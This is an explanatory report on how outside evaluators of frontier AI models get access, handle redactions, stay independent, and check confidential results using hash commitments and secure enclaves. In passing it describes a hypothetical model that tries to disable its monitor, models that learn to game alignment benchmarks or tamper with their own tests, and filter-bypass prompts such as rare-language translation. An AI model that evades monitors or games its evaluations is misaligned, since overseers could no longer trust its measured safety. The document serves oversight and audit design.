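| OpenAI with METR and Redwood, July–August | Code, documents and some technical staff, under escort | Unclear | Sensitive information | No independent right | Unclear |
| Anthropic with SecureBio (tier 1) | One chapter of a risk report | Unclear | Approval of the whole report | Unclear | Unclear |
| Anthropic, tier 2 | More than tier 1 | Unclear | Redactions, but no approval | Can challenge them publicly | Unclear |
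| Anthropic with METR (tier 3) | Similar to risk assessment staff | Customer data, privileged information, architecture | Narrowly defined redactions | Can describe and dispute them | Unclear, but Anthropic encourages staff to share |
| OpenAI with Apollo | Code, data and models for agreed claims | Material withheld on technical, security or property grounds | Confidential information, including evidence for conclusions | Can explain their effect | OpenAI; Apollo can suggest names |
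| OpenAI with METR, November | Model versions, training records and monitoring records from one run | Unclear | Confidential information | Can disclose major ones, under OpenAI's usual practice | Unclear |
| OpenAI with Transluce | Approved models and safety documents | Anything OpenAI hasn't approved | Confidential information | As for METR | OpenAI |
| OpenAI with Goodfire | Internal models and systems | Unclear | Confidential information | As for METR | Unclear |

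METR works with Anthropic and OpenAI under different terms, so readers shouldn't give its reports on them equal weight. If METR reported no serious problem at Anthropic, that would mean it found none after being able to look in most places where staff might find one, while the same finding about OpenAI would cover one training run.

### Findings that come from conversations

Apollo's agreement has a separate rule for what OpenAI employees tell Apollo's team. Apollo can publish this information only if OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo can say so and explain how the refusal limits the conclusions.

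Suppose an engineer tells Apollo that the monitoring system was off for nine days in August. Apollo can ask OpenAI to confirm this in a formal statement, and it can look for proof in the monitoring records, where nine days without an entry would probably be enough. If OpenAI refuses to confirm the gap and Apollo can't see the records, Apollo might state in its report that OpenAI declined to attest to a finding about monitoring, and that Apollo therefore can't conclude that monitoring was continuous. Readers wouldn't learn about the nine days, but they would know not to assume the system was always on.

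The rule is sensible because an engineer may misremember or know only part of the story, and a formal statement gives readers something they can later hold the company to. But independent proof requires access to records, and OpenAI controls that access too. The rule also covers only what Apollo hears. OpenAI selects the employees Apollo can talk to, and if anyone else approaches the team, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. That requirement might well deter an engineer with bad news from approaching Apollo.

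### The dispute over control

Developers fear that embedded staff will take proprietary information to rivals. Reuters reported in October that the measures under discussion included having employees watch evaluators at work and barring anyone embedded at one developer from working at another at the same time. The second measure would be hard on small organisations such as METR, which has fewer than 50 full-time staff and now has agreements with both Anthropic and OpenAI.

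The fear of leaks is reasonable. METR disclosed in August that attackers had stolen one of its access keys for public models earlier in the year and later probed its public-facing systems, though it believes they reached nothing sensitive. But a change in how a company rewards a model during training may be both a valuable trade secret and the reason the model has started to hide its mistakes.

In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI endorsed "editorial independence" days later. But two people familiar with the talks told Reuters that, as recently as 5 October, both companies were seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish. One of those people said Anthropic's position seemed to have changed by 8 October.

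Both companies dispute this account. Anthropic said it didn't accurately describe all of its discussions, and that its past evaluators control their own methods, conclusions and publications. OpenAI said it wanted only to redact confidential information, not to approve the full text of reports, and that evaluators could disclose whether it had made major redactions. Redaction still leaves room for a good deal of control, because a company that defines "confidential" broadly can remove most of the evidence without approving or rejecting a report.

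On 14 October, the day before Anthropic announced its terms, METR proposed that developers allow private interviews with staff and timely publication, and be open about redactions and limits on access. By then, more than 200 signatories, including the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, had backed the evaluators' public letter on minimum conditions, which also calls for protection from retaliation. GovAI recommends detailed public reports at least every quarter and a clear procedure for escalating concerns. Anthropic's agreement with METR at least partly meets these recommendations, since METR can publicly dispute redactions.

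OpenAI's November terms drew more criticism. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised "employee-like access" in September. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, says in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that the assessors' access is very narrow and that only two of the four organisations seem to be allowed to talk to employees. None can read the company's internal Slack messages, where staff discuss their work. Mother Jones adds that OpenAI often approves the individual members of the evaluation teams and has acknowledged that METR's assessment will be narrower than METR proposed. Mowshowitz welcomes the agreements because OpenAI made them voluntarily, but agrees that they fall short of Altman's promise.

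OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluations exist yet, that it expects to deepen these relationships over time, and that assessors can ask to speak to employees who aren't on the approved list. The reply explains why OpenAI is starting with limited access, but it doesn't show that OpenAI has kept its promise. Limited access may be enough to test a narrow claim about one training run. It is much less suitable for finding problems that nobody thought to put in the agreement, which is where Von Arx says conversations with employees help most.

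OpenAI had also dismissed three employees who worked on safety. In October, a spokesperson told CNBC (2026) that the three had broken company policies on "accessing and handling sensitive company information". Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believe OpenAI dismissed them because of how they communicated with outside evaluators. Korbak had been the technical contact for two evaluators who investigated the Hugging Face incident. Balesni wrote that former colleagues were afraid to speak and worried that OpenAI would search their personal phones for messages to outsiders.

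OpenAI disputed that characterisation and said it was committed to embedding external assessors. Both accounts could be true, because a company could treat a message to an evaluator as a breach of its information rules. The public statements don't show what the employees shared or whether anyone had authorised it. Whatever happened, an agreement should state in writing what employees may tell evaluators, so that staff who want to help don't have to guess what could get them fired. It should also forbid retaliation against employees who stay within those limits.

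### Who pays the evaluators

An evaluator with the right to publish may still avoid harsh findings if it needs the developer's money. Anthropic is directly paying Faculty, a specialist AI business owned by the consultancy Accenture, for its embedded work. Anthropic says this is justified because the work is urgent, and thinks funding should eventually come from governments or a common pool. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, told CNBC that an auditor has to wonder whether an unfavourable report will make its business "dry up".

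METR is more financially independent. Its *Featured Research* page says that it accepts no compensation for its evaluations, although Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI have given it access and free use of their models. It raised about $71 million in commitments in the six months to August 2026, compared with $13.6 million in contributions in all of 2024. But METR still needs the developers' permission to do this work.

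Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR isn't independent enough. The essay quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of those employees. Gyges thinks that rules like those for financial auditors would probably require METR to withdraw from assessing Anthropic. Gyges also objects that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has. The October terms, announced a month later, limit Anthropic's control over METR's reports but, as announced, don't resolve the objection that Anthropic could end the arrangement.

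Goodfire's position is more awkward because it will help debug the models whose alignment it assesses, so a critical report could also be a criticism of its own work. Mowshowitz cites a report in The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. The refusal suggests some independence, but Mowshowitz still thinks Goodfire's task looks much like contract work for OpenAI.

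Apollo Research excludes staff from an evaluation if they have a financial interest in the organisation under test. This rule covers an employee who owns shares in the developer, but not an evaluator that needs the developer's next contract. Fathom, a policy nonprofit, proposes that governments license independent verification organisations to test whether developers meet safety criteria. The FRONTIER Act, a bill introduced in the US Congress in July, includes this idea. California has passed two related laws, one of which creates a register of AI auditors. Andrew Freedman, Fathom's chief executive, warns that evaluators who depend on large developers for revenue might "start rubber-stamping stuff". A licence wouldn't prevent that if the developer could still choose and pay its own evaluator. It would be harder for a developer to reward a favourable report if all developers paid into a shared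 fund and someone other than the developers assigned the evaluators.

### What each redaction removes

How much a redaction matters depends on which claim the missing fact supported. Suppose an evaluator writes in a draft that a model called Example-5 tried to disable its monitor in 2 of 400 runs, down from 32 of 400 for an earlier version. The evaluator attributes the drop to new training that rewarded the model for reporting faults in the monitor, and concludes that Example-5 is below the developer's limit of 2%.

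If the developer removes the sample size, readers learn only that Example-5 made an attempt in 0.5% of runs, and they can't tell whether the evaluator can rule out a true rate above the limit. With 2 attempts in 400 runs, the 95% confidence interval extends up to about 1.8%, which is below the limit. With 1 attempt in 200, the rate would still be 0.5%, but the interval would extend to about 2.8%, which is above it. The sample size probably wouldn't reveal a trade secret. The evaluator could publish the interval instead, but then anyone could work out the sample size, so removing it would be pointless.

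If the developer removes the model's name, the figures still show that some model is below the limit, but readers don't know whether it is the one the company uses or, for example, a small research model. They also couldn't compare the finding with a later incident involving Example-5. If the name is secret because the model is unreleased, the evaluator could call it "Model A", state that staff have used it for coding since September, and publish the name on the day of release.

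If the developer removes the description of the training, readers still see the drop from 32 attempts to 2, but they can't judge the explanation for it. The training exercises may have closely resembled the evaluator's tests, and the model may have learned to behave well only in those tests. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, describes this as a general problem with companies' alignment benchmarks, because it is hard to tell whether training has taught models to game them. An evaluator that has seen the training data could tell readers how similar the exercises were without revealing the technique, for example by reporting that none of them involved a monitor. Readers would have to trust the evaluator, but they would know what it had checked.

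Cotra argues more broadly that nobody can develop safety standards while relying on opaque judgement. Companies don't yet make standardised claims that an outsider can verify, and researchers have no settled way to measure whether a model might try to undermine human control. An evaluator's verdict alone is therefore less useful than a financial auditor's, because other financial auditors would apply much the same rules.

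### Clauses that limit the damage

An agreement should have a closed list of the categories of information that the developer can redact, with no catch-all such as "other confidential information". A reasonable list might contain customer data, legally privileged material, model architecture, specified training techniques, and unfixed security flaws. The agreement should also list what the developer can never remove: sample sizes, counts of failures and excluded runs, the limits on access, and the evaluator's conclusions. OpenAI's promise to Apollo not to request redactions simply because a finding is unfavourable is welcome but hard to enforce, because a company can usually find another reason. A closed list is easier to enforce, because it is easier to check whether a passage describes model architecture than to prove why the developer wanted it removed.

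Deadlines prevent a developer from blocking a report by not replying. The developer could have ten business days from receiving the draft to request redactions, after which the evaluator may publish. A request for attestation needs the same deadline, and the evaluator should be able to report silence as a refusal. A passage that describes an unfixed security flaw may need to be withheld for longer, perhaps 60 days, but the rest of the report can appear on time.

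The developer should give a reason for every redaction, naming the category and the harm that publication would cause. If the developer says that paragraph 14 gives the number of layers in an unreleased model, rather than only that it is sensitive, the evaluator can assess the objection and can often resolve it by rewriting the sentence.

The evaluator should mark each gap in the published report, for example with "two sentences removed: model architecture", and say whether the missing text affects a conclusion. A count of redactions by category at the front would help readers who look only at the summary. The evaluator should also mark any passage it has rewritten to avoid a redaction. METR flags only the most relevant redactions, which reduces clutter but makes readers rely on METR's judgement of what is relevant.

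The evaluator also needs a way to appeal. Under Anthropic's terms, METR can publicly dispute a redaction, but readers can't judge who is right because METR can't reveal the text. The parties could instead name an arbitrator in the agreement, such as a second evaluator or a retired judge with a technical adviser, who reads the passage in confidence and rules within ten business days. The evaluator would publish the rest of the report in the meantime, with the redaction marked "under appeal", and restore the text if the arbitrator decides it falls outside the agreed categories.

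## Checking a result when the evidence must stay confidential

Some evidence has to stay confidential even when the developer and the evaluator agree on everything. If the institute published all 100 items of its invented network test, it could no longer rely on them to test new models. Outsiders can still learn a good deal about the result, because someone they trust can examine the evidence for them and the institute can prove a few facts about its files without revealing them.

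### Disclosure in layers

An evaluator can give different people different parts of the evidence. The AAIMES Network distinguishes three audiences in Canada's contribution to its series on good practice. The public should get enough to understand the result, but nothing that helps anyone misuse a model. Trusted bodies, such as governments and independent oversight bodies, can receive more sensitive material under suitable controls. Developers may need the details of any vulnerabilities to fix them.

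The network's default is to be as open as possible, with exceptions for three kinds of material. Instead of publishing questions with dangerous content, evaluators should explain how they created and checked the dataset, perhaps with synthetic examples. They should describe methods of getting around safeguards only in general terms, so that nobody could work out the method from the description. If items could leak into training data, evaluators can publish some and withhold the rest.

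The table shows how these rules apply to the bundle for the network test, assuming that the institute's staff also tried 40 prompts designed to get round the model's filters and that three worked.

| Part of the bundle | Public | Trusted body | Developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manifest | All of it, once the model is public | All of it | All of it |
| Items and rubrics | How staff wrote and checked them, with two invented examples | All 100 | The two invented examples |
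| Harness | Tools, limits and budget | Full code and prompts | Tools, limits and budget |
| Prompts against the filters | "3 of 40 worked" | Full text | Full text of the three |
| Transcripts | Counts of passes, failures, refusals and crashes | All, with personal identifiers replaced | Those that show how the filters failed |
| Exclusions and conflicts of interest | All | All | All |

The developer gets fewer test items than the trusted body because it will train the next model. Its servers have already processed the items, but under zero data retention it has no copy. Attaching the items to a report would give it one.

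Evaluators also have to consider what readers could infer from details that look harmless. If the institute published the success rate for each type of prompt, and all three successes involved translating a request into a rare language, readers would learn which method to try.

This arrangement helps the public only if the trusted body reports what it checked. It might say that it read 40 items with their transcripts, would have changed two marks, and found no undisclosed exclusions. The AAIMES Network doesn't ask for such a statement. It suggests its own members as recipients of sensitive results, which makes sense because they are government institutes with relevant expertise. But some of them, such as AISI, depend on developers' goodwill, which could make them reluctant to publish an embarrassing correction.

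### A second evaluator under the same terms

A second evaluator can repeat the work if it accepts the same confidentiality terms as the first. It also needs permission from the developer, which controls the model snapshot, and from the first evaluator, which controls the test items. The two teams can then publish how closely their results agree without publishing any test content.

Suppose the institute's experts passed 56 of the 100 answers, and a second team, marking the same transcripts without seeing the first team's marks, passes 60. The scores are only four points apart, but the teams may disagree about more than four answers. If both passed 52 and both failed 36, they agreed on 88 and disagreed on 12. Teams that handed out 56 and 60 passes at random would still agree on about 51% of answers (0.56 × 0.60 + 0.44 × 0.40). Cohen's kappa, a common measure of agreement, corrects for this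 chance agreement. In this example kappa is (0.88 − 0.512) / (1 − 0.512), or about 0.75, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than chance. The teams should publish the four counts behind it (52, 36, 4 and 8), because the two scores alone don't show how often the teams disagreed.

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes that auditors repeat a sample of a developer's internal evaluations to confirm that the developer ran them as described. For the most demanding audits, it calls for several teams with "no shared dependencies". Teams that share a harness and judge model can easily make the same mistake, and teams that share a funder may be under the same pressure.

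Giving both evaluators identical terms can also suppress disagreement. If the developer can veto the first report, it can veto the second as well, and the public might see only the more favourable one. The second evaluator should therefore have an unconditional right to say publicly whether it reproduced the result, even if everything else stays confidential.

### Joint tests by government institutes

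Government institutes are well suited to such checks because they already handle restricted material. In 2024, the American and British institutes ran their first joint test of a model before its release, and the American institute published the results that November. According to FedScoop's *Anthropic model subject of first joint evaluation*, they tested an updated Claude 3.5 Sonnet on biology, cyber and software tasks and compared it with three other models. The updated Sonnet completed 90% of the non-expert cyber tasks and 36% of the apprentice-level ones. FedScoop gives one figure for each level, so readers can't tell whether both institutes obtained it. A joint test pools the institutes' expertise, but it provides an independent check only if each team produces its own score.

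The international network of institutes has published three larger exercises, mostly about methods. In the November 2024 pilot, members tested a model on two software platforms, Moonshot and Inspect. Singapore AI Safety Institute's *A pilot testing exercise from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* describes how they documented their approaches, debugged the code together and discussed how differences in method had affected the results. Without that documentation, a gap between two teams' scores could look like a failure to replicate when the teams had run different tests.

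The second exercise, in February 2025, covered cybersecurity and how well models follow safety rules in different languages. Singapore, Japan and the United Kingdom led the language work, according to the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025).

The third exercise, in July 2025, tested agents. Singapore led the work on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, in nine languages, while Britain led the work on cybersecurity. The two main measures in *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026) are how often the tested model passed and how often judge models disagreed with human markers. The markers could consult the judges' marks, which probably made the disagreement look smaller than it was. For example, if markers working alone would have disagreed with a judge on 15% of transcripts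 but deferred to it on a third of those, the measured rate would be 10%.

*Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) examines each institute's role in the three exercises, 29 records in all, and separates designing a test from running the models. This matters for replication because an institute that only runs someone else's test can't easily discover that the test is badly designed. The United States did not take part in the third exercise, and the review found no later exercise by the network.

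Two members, Singapore's and Korea's institutes, have since tested agents together. They gave agents 12 routine tasks, such as setting up accounts for a new employee, and looked for five types of data leak. According to *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026), each side contributed scenarios, harnesses and scoring criteria. This is closer to rebuilding an evaluation than re-running it, and it lets each team look for faults in the other's design.

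These exercises show that institutes can work together on shared tests, but none was designed to check a result that another institute had published while keeping the evidence confidential. That would be a useful next exercise, since Reuel and colleagues found in their survey of public results that scores often differ when several organisations report the same measure.

### Committing to a test before the run

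An evaluator can also prove that it didn't change its test after seeing the results. Before the run, it publishes a dated hash of the items, the rubrics and the counting rules. Computer scientists call this published hash a commitment. After the run, an auditor hashes the same files, and a match shows that they haven't changed. A commitment would stop the institute from deciding afterwards to leave out refusals and crashes, which would raise its 61% to 65%.

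A plain hash doesn't protect short answers. If a multiple-choice answer is a letter from A to D, anyone can hash the four letters and see which one matches. Even ten answers hashed together have only 4¹⁰ combinations, about a million, which a laptop can try in seconds. The evaluator adds a long random value before hashing and keeps it secret until an auditor needs to check the answer. With a 256-bit value, a guesser would have to try up to 2²⁵⁶ values for every possible answer. Each item needs its own random value, because revealing a shared one to check one item would let the auditor guess the answers to the others.

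If each item has its own hash, an auditor can check a sample without seeing the whole test. The evaluator can still publish just one hash by building a hash tree. It hashes each item, joins the hashes in pairs, hashes each pair, and repeats the pairing until one hash remains. This takes nine rounds for a test of 500 items. To open one item, the evaluator gives the auditor the item, its random value and at most nine other hashes, from which the auditor can recompute the published hash.

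Suppose the evaluator replaced 25 of the 500 items after the run, and the auditor opens 60 at random. The chance that the first item is unaltered is 475/500. If it is, the chance for the second is 474/499, and so on down to 416/441 for the sixtieth. Multiplying all 60 fractions gives about 0.038, so the auditor has about a 4% chance of missing every altered item. Opening 83 items reduces that chance to just under 1%.

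Small changes are harder to catch. If the evaluator replaced only five items, an auditor who opened 60 would miss them all about 53% of the time. But replacing five items can change the score by at most one percentage point, while replacing 25 can change it by up to five, so the auditor can choose a sample size based on how large an error would matter. The draw must come after the evaluator has published the hash and finished the run, because an evaluator that knew which 60 items the auditor would open could replace others.

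A matching hash doesn't show that the evaluator used the committed items in the run, so the auditor should also compare the opened items with the transcripts. It also doesn't stop an evaluator from committing to five versions of a test and opening only the most convenient one. Requiring evaluators to list their commitments publicly before each run, and to explain any they never open, would expose this.

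A developer could also commit to the tested weights by publishing a salted hash of them (a hash computed with a random value added). An auditor inside the company could later check that the released model has the same weights. Bucknall and colleagues suggest a simpler method, in which the developer gives each version an arbitrary identifier that reveals nothing about the model. Evaluators could then tell whether two tests were supposed to involve the same version, but they would have to trust the developer to assign the identifiers honestly.

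### When both parties have secrets

A commitment proves that a file hasn't changed, but it doesn't provide a way to run a secret test on a secret model. In Bucknall and colleagues' definition of this difficulty, P_M is the information that the model's owner wants to keep private, and R_E is the information that the evaluator needs from the owner. If the two sets overlap, there is a privacy problem. Similarly, P_E is the information that the evaluator wants to keep private, and R_M is the information that the owner needs from the evaluator. If these sets overlap as well, the problem is mutual.

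The second overlap is easy to miss because the developer doesn't need the evaluator's questions themselves. But it wants to know that the evaluator is staying within the agreed limits, and the obvious way to check is to watch the evaluator's prompts. Bucknall and colleagues argue that most proposals for secure testing protect the model but neglect the test. They compare this with the Volkswagen emissions scandal, in which software detected the official test from details such as steering wheel position and speed, then changed how the car controlled its emissions. Cheating would be easier for an AI developer, because it usually knows when a test is taking place and controls the model throughout.

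One objection is that keeping a test secret from the developer makes the evaluation worse. After an early audit by the organisation now called METR, Anthropic staff wrote that they could have helped the auditors find more concerning behaviour if they had known more about the audit's approach. Bucknall and colleagues accept that developers often know best how to test their own models, but would rather give evaluators more information about the model than give developers the test. They accept that evaluators may then waste time rediscovering things the developer already knows, because they think independence is worth it. Another objection is that the public should be able to examine evaluations. Bucknall and colleagues reply that an accreditation body could assess the evaluators, and that tests on less sensitive subjects can be more open.

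In 2025, Bucknall and colleagues suggested three ways to protect both the developer and the evaluator. First, a neutral intermediary could see everything and tell each side only what it needs to know, though developers would have to give up some control. Second, cryptographic methods could help, such as zero-knowledge proofs, which prove a statement without revealing the information behind it. But existing work had concentrated on protecting the model, and they knew of no work on a cryptographic guarantee that a developer wasn't storing an evaluator's prompts. The third way is special hardware, which evaluators have since tried on a commercial model.

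### The enclave pilot of 2026

A secure enclave is a protected part of a computer whose chip encrypts everything in memory, so that even the computer's owner can't read it. Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026), in *Double Blind Evals*, set out a procedure for running a confidential test on a confidential model inside one:

1. The developer prepares the model's weights and the code that runs it. The evaluator prepares the test items and scoring code.
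2. One party rents and starts the enclave. This lets it switch the enclave off but gives it no other special power.
3. Each party asks the enclave for a signed hash of its software and checks it.
4. If necessary, the parties exchange mock versions of the model and the test, so that each can write code that works with the other's.
5. Each party uploads its real files and code.
6. Each party reviews the other's code, in which secret passages may be blacked out, and approves it.
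7. The enclave runs the approved code and sends the results to whoever the parties have chosen.

Blacked-out code could copy the test questions and send them to the developer. The procedure therefore restricts this code to functions from an approved list, such as adding two tables of numbers, and the list includes none that can send data out.

Google DeepMind supplied Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a small commercial model, for two tests coordinated with PySyft, software developed by the nonprofit OpenMined. In the first, AVERI used prompts from AILuminate, a safety benchmark made by the industry consortium MLCommons, on subjects including weapons, cyberattacks and self-harm. The prompts came from a reserve that no model had processed before. In the second, Singapore's institute used its own private prompts to see whether the model would produce content harmful in Singapore's context. According to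 OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, neither evaluator could see the weights, and Google DeepMind couldn't see the prompts or the responses. AVERI staff decrypted and marked the responses to their own prompts.

The parties relied on attestation, a signed report of what software the enclave has loaded. The chip derives a signing key from secret numbers set at the factory, and the manufacturer vouches for that key. As the enclave starts, each layer of software hashes the next before handing over control. Each party sends a fresh random number for the enclave to include in the report, so that nobody can pass off an old report as a new one. The party then compares the hashes in the report with the ones it expects, and uploads its files only if the hashes match.

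In the pilot, the attested software included PySyft and the Google code that runs Gemini. A hash shows only that a program hasn't changed, so the parties also need to know what the program does. AVERI could neither inspect some proprietary parts of Google's code nor restrict them to the approved list, and rewriting them would have taken too much engineering work. Google told AVERI about this limitation beforehand, and AVERI accepted it.

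The pilot shows that two organisations can run such a test, but Trask and colleagues report no scores, so readers learn nothing about how safe the model is. The paper also gives the AILuminate version as 1.0 in one place and 1.4 in another.

### What an enclave can't guarantee

An enclave protects its users as long as the cloud company and the chip maker don't work together against them. In the pilot, Google owned both the tested model and the cloud. Its services also signed and verified the attestation report, and outsiders couldn't build an identical copy of the enclave's operating system from source, because each build requires private signing keys. Trask and colleagues acknowledge these last two points as weaknesses. An evaluator that doubted Google's promise not to store prompts therefore still had to trust Google to some extent. The enclave did protect against accidents, such as an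 employee copying the wrong file, because breaking its protection would take deliberate effort. Running the enclave on another company's cloud would reduce the need to trust Google.

Information can also escape through side channels, such as how long a computation takes or how much power it uses. For example, if a model refuses dangerous requests in two seconds but answers other requests in forty, someone who can time the responses could estimate the refusal rate without reading them. Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues warn in *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation* that large clusters create more opportunities for such leaks, because the timing of messages between chips may reveal how a model works.

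They also ran the 2024 forerunner of the pilot, in which Anthropic and AISI tested an old public model, GPT-2, on five rows of a biology dataset. Agreeing on the test and running it took 28 minutes and 3 seconds. Moving the files and computing took 71 seconds of that. People spent the rest of the time preparing and approving the work, even though everyone was on the same call.

Confidential computing slows the work by less than 5%, according to a 2026 report by Trask and colleagues. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) finds that on newer chips, changes to software and settings remove most of the overhead. Legal agreements and code review take more effort than the computing itself, and larger models would also add work. The pilot used one chip with 80 gigabytes of memory. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, would need at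 least 13 such chips just to hold its weights, and the connections between them would also need protection.

Trask and colleagues speculate that an enclave could also stop a model from tampering with its own test, because the hash would no longer match and the run would halt. This seems to need more than the system they describe, which hashes software as it loads and so wouldn't necessarily detect a later change in memory.

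The most important limit is that the test may be bad. An enclave can run a faulty rubric exactly as written, and confidentiality makes the fault harder to find because fewer people see the questions. A second evaluator would need the full log to re-score the test, so the first evaluator should save an encrypted copy before the enclave shuts down.

### Deeper access with controlled output

The pilot gave the evaluators only black-box access. Evaluators who want to study a model's internals pose a greater risk to the developer. Tlaie and Farrell (2025), in *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations*, describe "de facto white-box" access, in which evaluators can run any analysis on a model without being able to copy its weights. (They considered work at the developer's premises preferable but unfeasible, an obstacle that the embedded agreements of 2026 have partly removed.)

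*Securing deep third-party frontier AI evaluations*, a paper for the 2026 ICML machine learning conference, proposes a three-part design for such access. Secure hardware protects the model and the test. A standard interface gives evaluators measurements of the model's internal computations but not the weights themselves. All results pass through a controlled exit that limits how much anyone could extract. Evaluators could use this system to look for suppressed abilities, hidden mechanisms or dangerous knowledge that a developer failed to remove.

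A limit on the amount of data leaving the system would protect the weights well. At 10 megabytes a day, copying a terabyte of weights would take about 274 years. But a secret such as the number of layers in a model fits into a few bytes, so the system also has to control what the data contains. If the developer alone decides what can leave, it could block a damaging result by calling it a trade secret. The paper offers three arrangements that distribute trust differently among the parties. It describes the secure hardware as ready for use, but the interface still has to be built and tested.

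This gap between designs and practice is common. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) reports that researchers agree secure infrastructure can give outsiders deeper access, but notes that much of what is possible is not yet in use.

### What a public reader still has to trust

Brundage and colleagues offer a way to compare these methods using four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which describe how much confidence an audit of a developer can justify. The Access Levels of Charnock and colleagues instead describe what an evaluator may see. The cost estimates below are very uncertain.

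| Level | Typical audit | What the auditors take on trust | Estimated cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months; mostly black-box tests of one system | Most of what the company tells them | $300,000–600,000 |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months; partial access to internals, sample logs, staff interviews | That the samples are representative and the company isn't actively deceiving them | $1 million or more |
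| AAL-3, high | Several years; full access and continuous monitoring | That the monitoring works and at least one auditor is honest and competent | Several million dollars a year |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; independent teams, hardware checks and surprise inspections | That nobody has a completely new way to cheat | Several million dollars a year |

In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues considered only AAL-1 achievable. They expected AAL-2 to become possible by mid-2026 with enough investment, and thought AAL-3 and AAL-4 might follow in 2027. They recommended AAL-1 as a minimum for developers of advanced models and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading developers.

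A public reader has to trust the auditors and everything the auditors took on trust. The next table shows what this means for each method. The levels are only a rough match because Brundage and colleagues rate whole audits, not single techniques.

| Method | What a public reader can check | What the reader must take on trust | Nearest level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layered disclosure | Whether the published counts add up to the score | That the evaluator described the hidden evidence fairly | AAL-1 |
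| Second evaluator | How closely two teams' published results agree | That both teams are honest and don't share a mistake | AAL-2, if they also have its deeper access |
| Hash commitment | That the evaluator published the hash before the run | The auditor's word that the files match it, and the quality of the test | None alone; AAL-4 includes tamper-evident logs |
| Secure enclave | The software's hashes, if the parties publish them and others can rebuild the software | The chip makers, any code nobody inspected, and the evaluator's questions and marking | AAL-1 for the 2026 pilot; AAL-4 includes hardware attestation |

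The pilot ranks low despite its advanced technology because it tested one model from the outside. Brundage and colleagues warn of "abstraction errors", in which auditors are right about the part they examined but wrong about the company's overall risk. Even if an enclave proves which weights the evaluator tested, the company may use the same weights with different filters and tools, or run a riskier model internally.

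The methods also protect against different failures, so an evaluator should choose based on which failure is most likely. If it fears that a developer will train on its questions, an enclave is the best protection. If critics might suspect that it adjusted the scoring afterwards, a hash protects against that and costs almost nothing. If neither is a concern, a second evaluator is probably the best use of limited money, because it could find faults like those that Kirgis and colleagues found in τ-Bench Airline, which neither a hash nor an enclave would have revealed.
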